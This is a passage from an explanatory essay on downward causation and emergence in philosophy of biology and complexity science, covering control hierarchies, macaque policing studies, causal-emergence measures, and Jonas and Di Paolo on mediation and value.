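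2. Non-adaptive information control: a feedback loop reduces the gap between the actual state and a fixed goal, so the starting state hardly matters. A thermostat does this for a room, and the body does it for its own temperature.
3. Adaptive selection: higher-level conditions preserve some lower-level variants and eliminate others. Polar bears have genes for white fur and American black bears have genes for black fur because they live in different surroundings. Campbell's termite jaw also belongs here.
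4. Adaptive information control: experience changes the goals of a feedback loop, as when an animal learns what a sound signals and then moves in response to it.
5. Intelligent top-down causation: people use symbols to work out what would follow from choosing one goal or another. The plans for a jumbo jet lead people to put billions of atoms in place, and the plans are not identical to any one person's brain state.

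Ellis puts values in the last class, because they determine which lower-level goals people find desirable or acceptable.

Like Woodward, he tests for a top-down effect by changing the higher-level conditions. He also looks for equivalence classes, which are sets of different lower-level states with the same higher-level outcome. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) identifies such a class in bacteria. *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* have versions of an RNA-processing enzyme, RNase P, that differ in shape and in how they behave in the test tube. When a European team swapped them in living cells, each did the other's job under standard growth conditions. Auletta and colleagues take this as a sign that the cell controls the function from above. The experimenters' more modest explanation, that the two enzymes share the features essential to the job, seems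 sufficient to account for the result.

The main weakness of Ellis's account is that the context is often outside the things it affects. In one of his examples, reducing the volume of a gas makes its molecules move faster. But they speed up because they bounce off an advancing piston, which is not part of the gas. Similarly, a bear's DNA is not part of the Arctic ice. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) restates the first four classes in terms of functional dependence and coarse-graining (replacing many detailed states with a summary such as an average). It deliberately sets aside what else a relation needs to be causal, so the formal description doesn't settle whether the whole is a cause.

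Lower-level parts pass their results upward, and over longer periods they can change the context itself. For example, social roles shape individuals, who gradually alter the roles. The thermostat needs only feedback. Plans and environments affect what happens at lower levels, but they are not made up of the parts they affect. A computer's wiring is part of the computer, though it is also just the way its components affect one another.

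### Constraints that maintain one another

Mossio and colleagues define a constraint more strictly. A structure constrains a process over a given period if it affects the process while its own relevant features are unchanged by the process. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen in this sense. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and their layout stays the same as the oxygen passes through. Over longer periods the vessels deteriorate and need repair, so they count as a constraint only on the shorter timescale.

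In a living thing, constraints maintain one another. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the molecules that renew the membrane. Mossio and colleagues call this closure. At least some of the conditions that maintain each constraint depend on another constraint, which in turn depends on the first. Each constraint is precarious because it would decay without the others. The water cycle does not have closure, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* separates closure from feedback in a similar way. Two things that influence each other form a feedback loop, but the loop lacks closure, as in the quarrel, unless they jointly produce and maintain the constraints that allow them to operate.

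Mossio and colleagues use a simpler system, a thin layer of liquid heated from below, to examine the idea that the whole in such a system must act on its own parts. Above a certain temperature difference, the liquid organises itself into hexagonal cells in which billions of molecules circulate together, with neighbouring cells turning in opposite directions. Some philosophers say that each cell constrains the molecules it consists of. Mossio and colleagues reply that the cell just is those molecules in that arrangement, as a sceptic would say of the snow crystal's shape. The cell does help to maintain itself, but by drawing in liquid from its surroundings.

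Schmietendorf (2026), in *How causal is “circular causality”?*, is similarly cautious about the physics of self-organisation, in which a few slowly changing variables seem to govern many fast ones. The mathematics shows that the slow variables can represent the behaviour of the whole system, but not that they are causes. The anti-reductionist reading assumes that microscopic laws leave the motion partly undetermined, so that the larger pattern can determine the rest, but the theory starts from microscopic equations that fully specify the dynamics.

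Mossio and colleagues reach the same conclusion about organisms. They count only constraints as parts of a living organisation, not the material that flows through it. The heart and the blood sustain each other, but the body as a whole never acts on the heart. When a part "depends on the whole", it depends on the network of other constraints. They accept that speaking as if the whole acted on its parts can be useful when nobody can describe all the interactions. Taken literally, this would mean that the same molecule obeys different laws at different levels, and they know of no biological case that clearly requires that claim.

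This answer depends partly on what counts as a constituent. If the blood is part of the body, as one could reasonably say, then one part acts on another, which still isn't the whole acting on its parts.

Cuciniello (2026) discusses a harder problem, raised by the philosopher Teufel, in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* Suppose an organism acts at noon and thereby changes its own parts by one o'clock. If a whole is the sum of its parts, the organism at one o'clock is not strictly the one that acted. If it is strictly the same organism, it has caused its own causes. Cuciniello argues that the basic closure account is compatible with mechanism, but only supports a narrow view of purpose as physiological self-maintenance. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in human values, because acting on a value, such as by honouring a promise, is not much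 like maintaining a membrane.

On this account, matter and energy travel upward and rebuild the constraints that channel them. The account requires that constraints affect processes at other levels, but not that a whole affect its own constituents.

### Targets set by a higher loop

Another control system can set a thermostat's target. William Powers, an American control theorist, based a theory of behaviour on this idea in a 1973 book. In his hierarchy, a higher loop sets the reference value, or target, of the loop below instead of specifying muscle movements. The lower loop then does whatever brings its own sensed value close to that target. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, similarly describes feedback control as having goals that apply at one level but come from another.

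Suppose someone wants to push on a door with a force of 100 newtons. A lower loop controls the force of the arm muscle, and an upper loop controls the total force on the door. In each loop, r is the target, p is the sensed value and e is the error. With invented gains of 9 and 10, the lower loop is:

e₁ = r₁ − p₁

p₁ = 9e₁ + d

Here 9e₁ is the drive to the muscle, and d is a disturbance such as fatigue. The upper loop is:

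e₂ = r₂ − p₂

r₁ = 10e₂

p₂ = p₁ + h

The term h is any force that a helper adds. The two loops meet at r₁, which is the upper loop's output and the lower loop's target. Solving the equations gives:

p₂ = 0.9r₂ + 0.01d + 0.1h

With r₂ at 100, the loops settle at these values, in newtons:

| Situation | Force on the door, p₂ | Muscle's target, r₁ | Muscle's force, p₁ | Drive to the muscle, 9e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
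| Rested and alone (d = 0, h = 0) | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Tired (d = −50, h = 0) | 89.5 | 105 | 89.5 | 139.5 |
| A friend adds 50 (d = 0, h = 50) | 95 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

The force stays a little below 100 newtons because a loop of this kind needs some error to produce any output. Fatigue would reduce the force by 50 newtons without any control and by 5 with the lower loop alone and a fixed target, but it reduces it by only 0.5 with both loops. An observer who measured only the force on the door would hardly notice a change, even though the drive to the tired muscle has risen by 55 per cent. When a friend helps, the muscle's target falls by half, although nothing in the lower loop detects the friend.

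Sensed values travel upward and targets travel downward. Powers also proposed a test of whether a system controls a variable. An experimenter disturbs the variable and checks whether it moves much less than it would without control.

The main weakness here is that the levels are ranks, not levels of composition. The upper loop does not consist of lower loops. They are two circuits in one nervous system, related like Craver's colonel and corporal, so the account needs only feedback and a signal from one part to another. *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* makes a stronger claim, that feedback control between levels allows the whole to act on its parts in the brain. But something has to compare the state of the whole with a target, and if a particular circuit does this, one part is controlling others. Cuciniello reports that DiFrisco and Gawne make the same criticism about organisms in general.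 They find that where biologists credit the whole organism with control, as with daily rhythms, specific parts such as neurons are responsible.

### Parts that estimate the whole

An employee who stays late because everyone else seems to is responding to an estimate of what the whole office does. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, bases an account of downward causation on such estimates. Scientists coarse-grain when they describe a gas by its temperature instead of the speeds of its molecules. Flack argues that the members of a living system also coarse-grain, because a slowly changing summary is often a better guide to what will happen next than the latest event. In her view, simple feedback becomes downward causation when the parts adjust their behaviour to their estimates of such a summary.

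Flack's main example is the distribution of power among pigtailed macaques. Two monkeys fight from time to time, and the results depend on experience and allies as well as size. Once one of them perceives that it is likely to lose, it starts to bare its teeth silently at the other in peaceful moments. This signal of subordination almost always goes in one direction within a pair, and it summarises their past fights, so neither monkey needs to remember them in detail. Each monkey also seems to keep rough track of how many signals it receives and from whom, which lets it estimate its own power. Flack defines power as the degree of consensus in the group that a monkey can win fights. The distribution of power changes much more slowly than the fights behind it. Monkeys at the top can break up other animals' fights at little risk, because nobody challenges them.

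Flack calls downward causation "apparent" when at least some members of a system adjust to their estimates of a summary of its state, even if those estimates are poor. She calls it "effective" when the summary predicts the system's future and withstands small disturbances, and when nearly all members use it and largely agree about it. Their estimates must also become more informative about what the members actually do.

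Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, tested what powerful monkeys do for their group. They studied 84 captive macaques at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia over 20 weeks in 1998. Three high-ranking males and the top-ranking female did most of the effective policing, averaging 34.5 interventions each, compared with 5.8 for the other 44 adults and sub-adults. On a randomly chosen day every two weeks, the researchers confined the three males indoors for ten hours, where they had only limited contact with the others. They left the female in place because removing her might have upset the female hierarchy. They observed the group for 78 hours without the males and 156 hours with them.

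Aggression increased while the males were away, and its average intensity in interventions rose from 3.13 to 3.57 on the researchers' scale. Friendly contact and reconciliation after fights decreased. The share of aggression that went both ways barely changed, at 28 per cent with the males and 29 per cent without them. This counts against the alternative explanation that the remaining monkeys were competing for the vacant ranks, since more victims should then have fought back. Vets also removed a low-ranking female during the study because of illness, and her absence did no comparable harm.

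Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, used the same removals to study who groomed, played with and sat near whom. Removing three males would shrink any network because their own friendships are lost too. To account for this, the researchers deleted the males from the data for ordinary days and compared the result with the network they observed when the males were absent. The remaining monkeys had significantly fewer grooming and play partners when the males were actually absent, but the number of partners they sat in contact with did not change significantly. The policing males had apparently helped the other monkeys maintain friendships with one another.

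The evidence that policing matters in this group is good, but it supports Flack's route less directly. The experimenters removed three animals, whereas a test of the route would require changing the others' estimates of power while leaving the animals in place. The removals have also had little independent replication. *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system* again uses Flack's 1998 data on pigtailed macaques at Yerkes. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, studied seven other captive groups, all of rhesus macaques, and argue that interventions on one side of a fight can also serve as policing. Their work supports the idea that policing benefits groups, but does not test whether monkeys estimate their group's distribution of power.

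In this account, fights and signals influence the group level, and the monkeys' estimates of the distribution of power guide their behaviour in return. Feedback between individuals is not enough for Flack, because the monkeys have to respond to something about the group as a whole. But each monkey acts on its own estimate. If the real distribution of power changed and no monkey noticed, none would behave differently. A mistaken estimate that they all shared would guide them as effectively as an accurate one, at least for a while. The account therefore supports diachronic downward causation through what the members perceive. It also fits Hodgson's rule that social explanations must go through individuals.

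### Reshaped options

Most cells cannot estimate anything like a distribution of power. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) treats every mind as a collective intelligence whose parts are competent in their own right. He claims that a larger system can steer its cells by altering the gradients they follow, without giving them detailed instructions. These gradients are differences in voltage, chemical concentration or mechanical stress that make some responses easier than others.

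Suppose some state of a cell, x, always changes in whichever direction lowers x². The cell then settles at x = 0. If the surrounding tissue adds a term, −4x, the cell follows the same rule but now lowers x² − 4x, so it settles at x = 2. In his 2020 paper, Ellis calls this kind of added term an effective potential and counts it as one of the basic forms of downward causation.

Planarian flatworms provide a biological example. A piece cut from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Its cells are connected by gap junctions, channels that let ions pass directly between cells, so each cell's voltage depends partly on its neighbours. If experimenters briefly block these channels after the cut, some pieces grow a head at both ends. When cut again later in plain water, these worms can regrow two heads, although their DNA sequence is unchanged. Levin interprets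 this to mean that the electrical pattern across the tissue stores the target anatomy and that the cells build towards it. He also attributes cancer partly to a breakdown in this kind of connection between cells.

The ion flows of individual cells act upward by together making up the pattern, but each cell responds only to its own voltage and to signals that reach it. The drug also acts on the channels, so the experiment does not change the pattern while leaving the contacts between cells alone. Feedback between neighbouring cells alone might explain the second head. Downward causation of the medium kind would also require the same overall pattern to produce the same anatomy even when the details in individual cells differed.

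Levin thinks the right way to describe a system is the one that lets people predict and control it most efficiently. By that standard, it may be right to say that a tissue has a target if doing so helps researchers find treatments. But a description can be useful without identifying a cause, as Schmietendorf's point about slow variables shows. Levin notes that researchers can test his electrical hypotheses without accepting his broader views about minds.

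### Predictions and precision

Active inference replaces targets with predictions. It belongs to the free-energy principle, which Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, apply to systems from single cells to organisms in their environments. Living things stay within a limited range of states, so some sensory states are very improbable for them. A fish, for example, is rarely out of water. The "surprise" of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), which is larger the less probable s is. An organism cannot calculate this directly, but it can reduce a quantity called free energy:

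F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's current estimate of the causes of s is from the best possible estimate. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise.

In the brain, the theory usually takes the form of a hierarchy. Each level predicts the state of the level below, which sends back the error. Suppose a person's elbow is bent at 60 degrees and a higher level predicts 90. Let s be the sensed angle, m the prediction from above and μ the estimate at the level between them. The weights πₛ and πₘ are precisions, which represent how reliable the senses and the prediction are. In a simple version of the model, the estimate changes at a rate proportional to:

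πₛ(s − μ) − πₘ(μ − m)

The first term pulls the estimate towards the senses and the second pulls it towards the prediction. It settles at a weighted average:

μ = (πₛs + πₘm) / (πₛ + πₘ)

If πₛ is 1 and πₘ is 2, the estimate is 80 degrees. If πₛ is 9 and πₘ is 1, it is 63 degrees. A higher level can therefore change the lower level's estimate by changing only the weights, not its own prediction. Movement can also reduce the error. The muscles can bend the arm until the sensed angle matches the estimate, and if the prediction stays at 90 degrees, the arm ends up at 90 degrees too.

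The prediction then works much like a target in Powers's model, but it is easier to revise because errors, multiplied by their precision, travel upward and can change it. In the door example, by contrast, nothing that happens to the muscle changes the wish to push with 100 newtons.

This exchange requires only feedback, and the levels in the brain are again ranks rather than levels of composition. Ramstead and colleagues can also describe levels of composition, however, because they define a system by its Markov blanket, a set of boundary states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. A cell's blanket includes the membrane's surface, which the outside affects, and the protein filaments the cell uses to act on its surroundings. Cells make up organs, which have their own blankets, and so on up to the organism and its environment.

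But a blanket around an organ shows only that influences between the inside and the outside pass through its boundary. Anyone who claims that the organ also sends predictions to its own cells has to find those signals. Ramstead and colleagues also say that which boundary is most relevant depends partly on what researchers want to explain, and that the free-energy principle does not by itself explain how any living system works. *A Tale of Two Principles* mentions a related criticism from other philosophers, that the principle is not specific enough. If it fits almost anything that persists, its fit to a person, an organ and a cell is weak evidence that any of them steers the others.

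## Measuring whether a higher level adds causal influence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much causal influence each level has. Their oldest measure, effective information, compares causation within a higher-level description with causation within a lower-level one. A later measure directly quantifies the influence of a whole on its parts.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013. Its central quantity, effective information (EI), is the amount that a system's present state reveals about its next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with an equal chance for each possibility:

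EI = H(E) − the average of H(E | c)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state before anyone knows which state the experimenter set. H(E | c) is the uncertainty that remains after learning that the experimenter set state c.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, illustrate the theory with a system that has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves to any of those three with probability 1/3. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so H(E) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. After state 4 there is no uncertainty, but after each of the others there are log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average is about 1.19 bits, so:

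EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

We can now group states 1 to 3 as A and rename state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, H(E) is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains, so EI is 1 bit. This is higher than the EI of the ungrouped description, and in the theory such an increase is called causal emergence.

Grouping has a cost, because a system with two states can transmit at most 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for a system with four. But the lower-level description achieves only 41 per cent of its maximum, whereas the grouped one achieves all of it. A second formula separates the two effects:

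EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Here n is the number of states. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successor. In the example, grouping raises determinism from 0.41 to 1 and leaves degeneracy at zero.

Grouping states can also raise EI in a deterministic system. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, discusses a system of eight states in which the first seven all lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. EI is only 0.54 bits, because most states have the same effect. Grouping the first seven into a single state raises it to 1 bit.

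A, however, is a set of alternative states of one system, not a whole made of parts. Craver would call this a level of description. The calculation also concerns A's effect on whether A or B comes next, not its effect on any component. So even a genuine gain in EI supports only causation within a higher level, unless one accepts Kim's inference from that to downward causation.

### What a whole predicts about its parts

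Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, define downward causation by dividing information into three kinds. If two people have read the same letter, their information about its contents is redundant. If only one of them has read it, her information is unique. Information is synergistic when we can get it only by combining the sources. For example, if a landing light has a switch at each end of the stairs, we can't learn anything about whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but we can tell from the positions of both.

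Let X be the parts of a system and V a feature of the whole, such as an average. V must supervene on the parts, so it adds no predictive power for someone who already knows the state of every part. In the simplest case, V exerts downward causation on part j if:

Un(V at t; Xⱼ at t′ | X at t) > 0

In words, V at time t has information about that part at a later time t′ that no single part has at t. A stricter version also excludes information that any pair of parts, or any larger group up to a chosen size, has at t.

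In a minimal example by Rosas and colleagues, a row of coins starts at random. At the next step, the first coin shows heads if the number of heads was even and tails if it was odd, while the other coins land at random. No single coin helps to predict the first coin, but whether the number of heads was even predicts it perfectly. In a variant, every coin lands at random except that an even number of heads tends to stay even. This property of the whole row then helps to predict its own future but not how any single coin will land, which they call causal decoupling.

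They call such influence irreducible, but it is irreducible only to the parts taken singly or in small groups. All the coins together predict the first coin just as well. Turning over any one of them at the start also changes how the first coin comes out, so each coin is a cause by Woodward's interventionist test. The definition therefore identifies a joint influence that can't be divided among the parts, not an influence beyond theirs, so Kim's exclusion argument is unaffected.

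The result also depends on how the system is divided into parts. Rosas and colleagues accept that a system may show emergence under one division but not another. If one of the recorded variables were whether the number of heads is even, that variable alone would predict the first coin, and the downward causation would disappear.

### Cells on a grid, flocks and a monkey's wrist

The full division of information is hard to calculate for large systems, so Rosas and colleagues also provide shortcuts. They use mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

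Ψ = I(V at t; V at t′) − the sum over all parts i of I(Xᵢ at t; V at t′)

Δ = the largest value, for any part j, of I(V at t; Xⱼ at t′) − the sum over all parts i of I(Xᵢ at t; Xⱼ at t′)

A positive Ψ establishes emergence, and a positive Δ establishes downward causation. A third quantity, Γ, is the most information that V gives about the future of any single part. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V is causally decoupled. Negative values of Ψ and Δ are inconclusive, because the sums count information more than once when several parts share it.

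The first test used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called particles, hold together and can collide. Rosas and colleagues set pairs of particles facing each other on a grid of 225 cells and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. V was the set of particle types present. Ψ was 0.58 and Γ only 0.009, so the types present at the start helped to predict the types left at the end, but barely helped to predict the final state of any one cell.

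In a simulated flock of ten birds, with V as the flock's centre, Ψ was positive only when the birds avoided their neighbours moderately. With strong avoidance, no lasting flock formed and the centre was hard to predict. With no avoidance, the centre was predictable, but the individual birds contained so much of the same information that the test was inconclusive.

The third test used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's brain, made while the monkey reached for things. Rosas and colleagues trained a program to estimate the position of the monkey's right wrist from the recordings, and used the estimate as V. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. When they shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the program, Ψ was significantly lower, so the smoothness of the brain signals alone didn't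 produce the result.

These are decent examples of emergence by Rosas and colleagues' definition, but not of downward causation. The reported results are for Ψ and Γ, not Δ. The low values of Γ in the grid and the monkey suggest decoupling, in which the whole predicts its own future but little about the future of any single part.

### An agent made of logic gates

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) studies a simulated agent whose larger units consist of smaller ones, so its levels are levels of composition. The agent moves left or right beneath falling blocks. It has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide, and it gets 97.7 per cent of them right. At the larger scale, it has two sensors, two motors and three internal elements, A, B and C. Each motor and internal element consists of 10 to 17 logic gates, and the agent has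 72 small elements in total. The gates update four times for every update of the larger elements.

Albantakis and colleagues used integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how much the constraints that a system places on itself depend on its being in one piece. Φ is the difference made to those constraints by the cut through the system that changes them least. It was 0.032 for the 43 gates inside A, B and C, and higher when A, B and C were treated as three units. At the scale of gates, this cut affected only the two gates it separated, but at the larger scale the same cut also changed how A and C constrained B. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, had already shown that Φ can be higher at a larger scale because larger elements can have more inputs and outputs in common than the small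 elements inside them.

The explanation of why the agent moved left also differed between the two scales. The agent moves left when one motor is on and the other is off. At the scale of the gates, the first motor's output was on because both of its inputs were on, and the second's was off because one of its inputs was off. Neither fact explains why the two outputs occurred together. At the larger scale, the combination had its own cause, which was that one sensor and A were off while C was on.

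This comparison is somewhat uneven because one step at the larger scale covers four steps of the gates. The two motor outputs share no inputs one gate step earlier, but they may share origins further back. When Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes backwards gate by gate, causal strength peaked at the output gates of A, B and C, so the gates alone are enough to identify which junctions matter. They accept that the gates are also enough to predict everything the agent does, but argue that prediction is different from causal explanation. They could not search every possible grouping, so some intermediate scale might have a higher Φ than either of the two they compared.

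### Who chooses the starting states

Aaronson's main objection to effective information is that the gain comes from changing the experiment between levels. At the lower level, the experimenter sets each of the four states equally often, which sets A three-quarters of the time. At the higher level, the experimenter sets A only half the time. If the two experiments match, the gain disappears:

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Information, four states | Information, two groups |
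|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each state, so 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 for each of states 1 to 3 and 1/2 for state 4, so 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This has to be so, because the exact state determines the group. Aaronson accepts that there are higher-level causes, for example that he scratched his nose because it itched, but he sees nothing in this that should trouble a reductionist. Rosas and colleagues have the related worry that setting the system to every state equally often gives weight to transitions it may never make when left alone.

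In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that Aaronson has misunderstood the theory. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives a more useful answer. If the higher-level experiment had to follow from the lower-level one, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contained. Experimenters choose between "on" and "off", not between arrangements of atoms. That is a good reason to test the switch by turning it on and off, but it doesn't show that the atoms have less influence than the switch.

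Hoel also revised the theory so that it no longer needs this choice. The new version, which he later published as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), starts from two properties of a cause c and its effect e:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c)

The score for a level is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. In the four-state system, the averages are 0.5 and 0.83, so the score is 0.33. After grouping, both averages are 1, so the score is 1. It is still 1 if the experimenter sets A three-quarters of the time, so matching the experiments at the two levels no longer removes the gain. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields. They found that the measures are based on sufficiency and necessity, or on closely related properties, and that causal emergence appears across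 them. In an earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), effective information was the most conservative measure.

The revision also groups states step by step and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score, instead of looking for a single winning level. In one eight-state system with four interchangeable states, a variant of the score based on determinism and degeneracy rises from 0.66 to 1 as those four merge, and further grouping adds nothing. Hoel then measures how widely the gains are spread over the steps. A system with structure at intermediate scales scored 2.07 bits on this measure, compared with 1.67 bits for a similar system without it. So far the method follows one chosen sequence of groupings, and a large system has too many possible groupings to search them all.

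### Whether grouping only removes noise

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic and still say that a grouped description looks stronger only because it leaves out what is hard to predict. A similar view, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls the "null hypothesis" of reductionism, is that the lowest level contains all the information and higher-level descriptions are merely convenient summaries.

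The four-state system shows that this is partly right. Grouping its states raises the score partly because the lower-level description has to predict which of four states comes next, and the grouped one only which of two. State 2 is always followed by A, so if both descriptions have to predict only the group, sufficiency is 1 for both. Necessity still differs, though. The system has to be in A for A to come next, but it doesn't have to be in state 2, since states 1 and 3 also lead to A. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat, whose reading requires a certain room temperature but no particular arrangement of air molecules.

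So grouping does more than remove noise, but not much more. It picks out a cause without irrelevant detail, just as "red" explains the pecking of Woodward's pigeon better than "scarlet" does. But it can also leave out relevant detail. Suppose states 1 to 3 each have a 1/2 chance of staying put and a 1/4 chance of moving to each of the other two. Their effects now differ, yet merging them still raises EI from 0.875 bits to 1 bit.

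The agent made of logic gates is a better answer to the objection about noise, because its gates are not random. On Hoel's theory, by contrast, causal emergence disappears if every lower-level state has exactly one successor and no two states share one. If the most basic laws of physics are like this, no higher level adds anything to a complete physical description. Hoel replies that such a description would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside it to intervene, so it would have no place for causation. Any model of a nerve cell or a person omits some influences, which then count as noise. This seems a fair defence of higher-level explanations in biology. But it means the higher level's added influence depends partly on what the model omits, which is a weak basis for saying that an organism has powers its particles lack.

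### Prediction and causation

Hoel in turn objects to measures built on mutual information, including Rosas and colleagues', because they depend on what a system happened to do while it was being recorded. For example, a component might copy its input perfectly but receive only the input 1 during the recording. The mutual information between input and output is then zero because neither varies, even though the input fully controls the output.

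Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that, when they work from observations, "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another. Their formulas can also be applied to data from experiments in which someone sets the states of the parts, which gives stronger evidence about causation. They add that prediction and intervention give similar answers when researchers have measured every relevant variable, but can differ radically when they haven't. Researchers can measure every relevant variable in the Game of Life, because the grid contains everything that affects it. But the 64 electrodes on one side of the macaque's brain miss most of its activity, so an unrecorded region could drive both the recorded signals and the movement of the wrist.

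## Whether each level adds a layer of mediation

Whether or not a higher level adds causal influence, it may lengthen the path between a need and the action that meets it. A bacterium that needs sugar absorbs it from the surrounding water. A person who needs sugar feels hungry, remembers that there is bread in the kitchen, wonders whether it is too close to dinner, and then decides whether to get up. The steps, signals and interpretations in between are called mediation. If each level adds more mediation, a system with many levels can misrepresent or override a need at many points.

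### Jonas on need and distance

The idea comes from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who developed it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He began working on it as a soldier in the Second World War. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife from the front, he already ranks living things by how fully they perceive the world.

Jonas starts from metabolism. Unlike a stone, an organism remains the same individual by continually replacing its matter. It does not depend on any particular atoms, but it must always take in new ones. Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom", and he regards metabolism as the most basic kind of mediation.

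A plant is rooted in the soil that feeds it, but an animal usually has to travel to its food, which takes time. As Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) explain in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life’s Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas’ Philosophical Biology*, Jonas thought that perception lets the animal detect distant food, emotion sustains its pursuit, and movement gets it there. A fox that smells a rabbit has to keep wanting it for the whole chase. Perception and desire help the fox survive, but they also bring new needs and satisfactions, and become part of the life that the fox preserves. Jonas considered it a paradox of life that its means change its ends in this way.

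Humans add image-making, which puts a picture or a word between the eye and the thing, so people can think about a bull that isn't there. They also reflect, turning this ability on themselves to compare how they live with an image of how a person should live. Jonas thinks this is why only humans can be happy or unhappy, beyond being satisfied or in pain, and why only they are capable of despair and suicide.

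### A ladder of value-generating processes

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, turn this into a ladder of processes that generate value. They are enactivists, who hold that organisms make sense of their surroundings by acting in them and not by building an inner picture of them. The main rungs are:

| Rung | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare self-production | Rebuilds itself and withstands some disturbances without monitoring its own state | An imagined minimal cell |
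| Adaptivity | Detects some changes that bring it closer to the limits of its viability, and counters them by changing internally | A sulphur bacterium that survives without oxygen in marine sediment |
| Action on the surroundings | Counters such changes by altering its relation to the environment | A bacterium that swims towards sugar |
| Animal movement | Perceives, wants and fears things at a distance | A fox hunting a rabbit |
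| Human image-making | Forms images of absent things and of itself | A person deciding what kind of parent to be |

Adaptivity is on the ladder because Di Paolo argued, in the earlier paper *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, that self-production alone does not explain how organisms make sense of anything. A merely robust cell either survives a change or doesn't, and it responds no differently to a change that nearly kills it than to one it survives easily. An adaptive cell does respond differently, so how good or bad conditions are for it affects what it does.

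Di Paolo and colleagues link increasing mediation to greater precariousness and new ways of generating value. However, they warn against equating a new bodily structure with a new kind of value. They think values evolved more gradually than structures, and that the relation between the two is largely unexplored.

### The bacterium that follows saccharin

Many bacteria swim in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles. They tumble less often when their receptors detect more sugar than a few seconds earlier, so on average they move towards sugar. Di Paolo and colleagues imagine a bacterium that swims towards saccharin in the same way, although saccharin does not feed it. The bacterium is following a sign of food that can occur without the food. A cell that only absorbed whatever drifted into it might starve or be poisoned, but it could not make this mistake because it would not be following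 signs.

The case is imagined, but similar ones are real. *Escherichia coli* swims towards alpha-methylaspartate even though it cannot use it as food. Its receptors detect the chemical much as they detect the amino acid aspartate. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami make a related point about glucose in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*. They think its meaning as an "attractant" cannot be reduced to its chemical properties.

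Even if receptors and chemistry explain all the swimming, as the sceptic about cell agency can again argue, they don't explain why reaching sugar is a success and reaching saccharin is a failure. To explain that, we have to mention that sugar keeps the bacterium alive. The bacterium's freedom is also very limited. It can follow a false sign of food, but it cannot come to care about anything other than its metabolism.

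### Donaldson's four modes of concern

People can care about such things, and the developmental psychologist Margaret Donaldson was struck by how readily they do. They invent goals, such as breaking a record, and then pursue them passionately. Di Paolo and colleagues adopt her distinction between four modes in which a mind can work:

- In the point mode, a person is concerned with the here and now, as when catching a falling cup.
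- In the line mode, concern extends to the recent past, the possible future and other places. Someone on a bus remembers that they left the oven on.
- In the construct mode, it extends to things that happen at some time or place, whether or not they involve the person. A historian asks why empires collapse.
- In the transcendent mode, it has no time or place, as in abstract mathematics.

Most animal activity is in the point mode, but so is skilled human practice. A pianist playing a fast passage is concerned with the next few notes. One person may use all four modes within an hour, so the modes don't correspond to rungs of the ladder.

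Di Paolo and colleagues speculate that children learn to move beyond the point mode through play. A child who makes a spoon move and sound like a car gives it a meaning the situation doesn't require, while still knowing it is a spoon. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they suggest that play begins as a substitute for satisfactions the child can't yet have. Later, children play for the sake of playing, and make rules that they then have to obey. A girl who has bounced a ball nine times in a row is unhappy if she can't beat nine, a target she set herself.

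### Steps, delays and freedom

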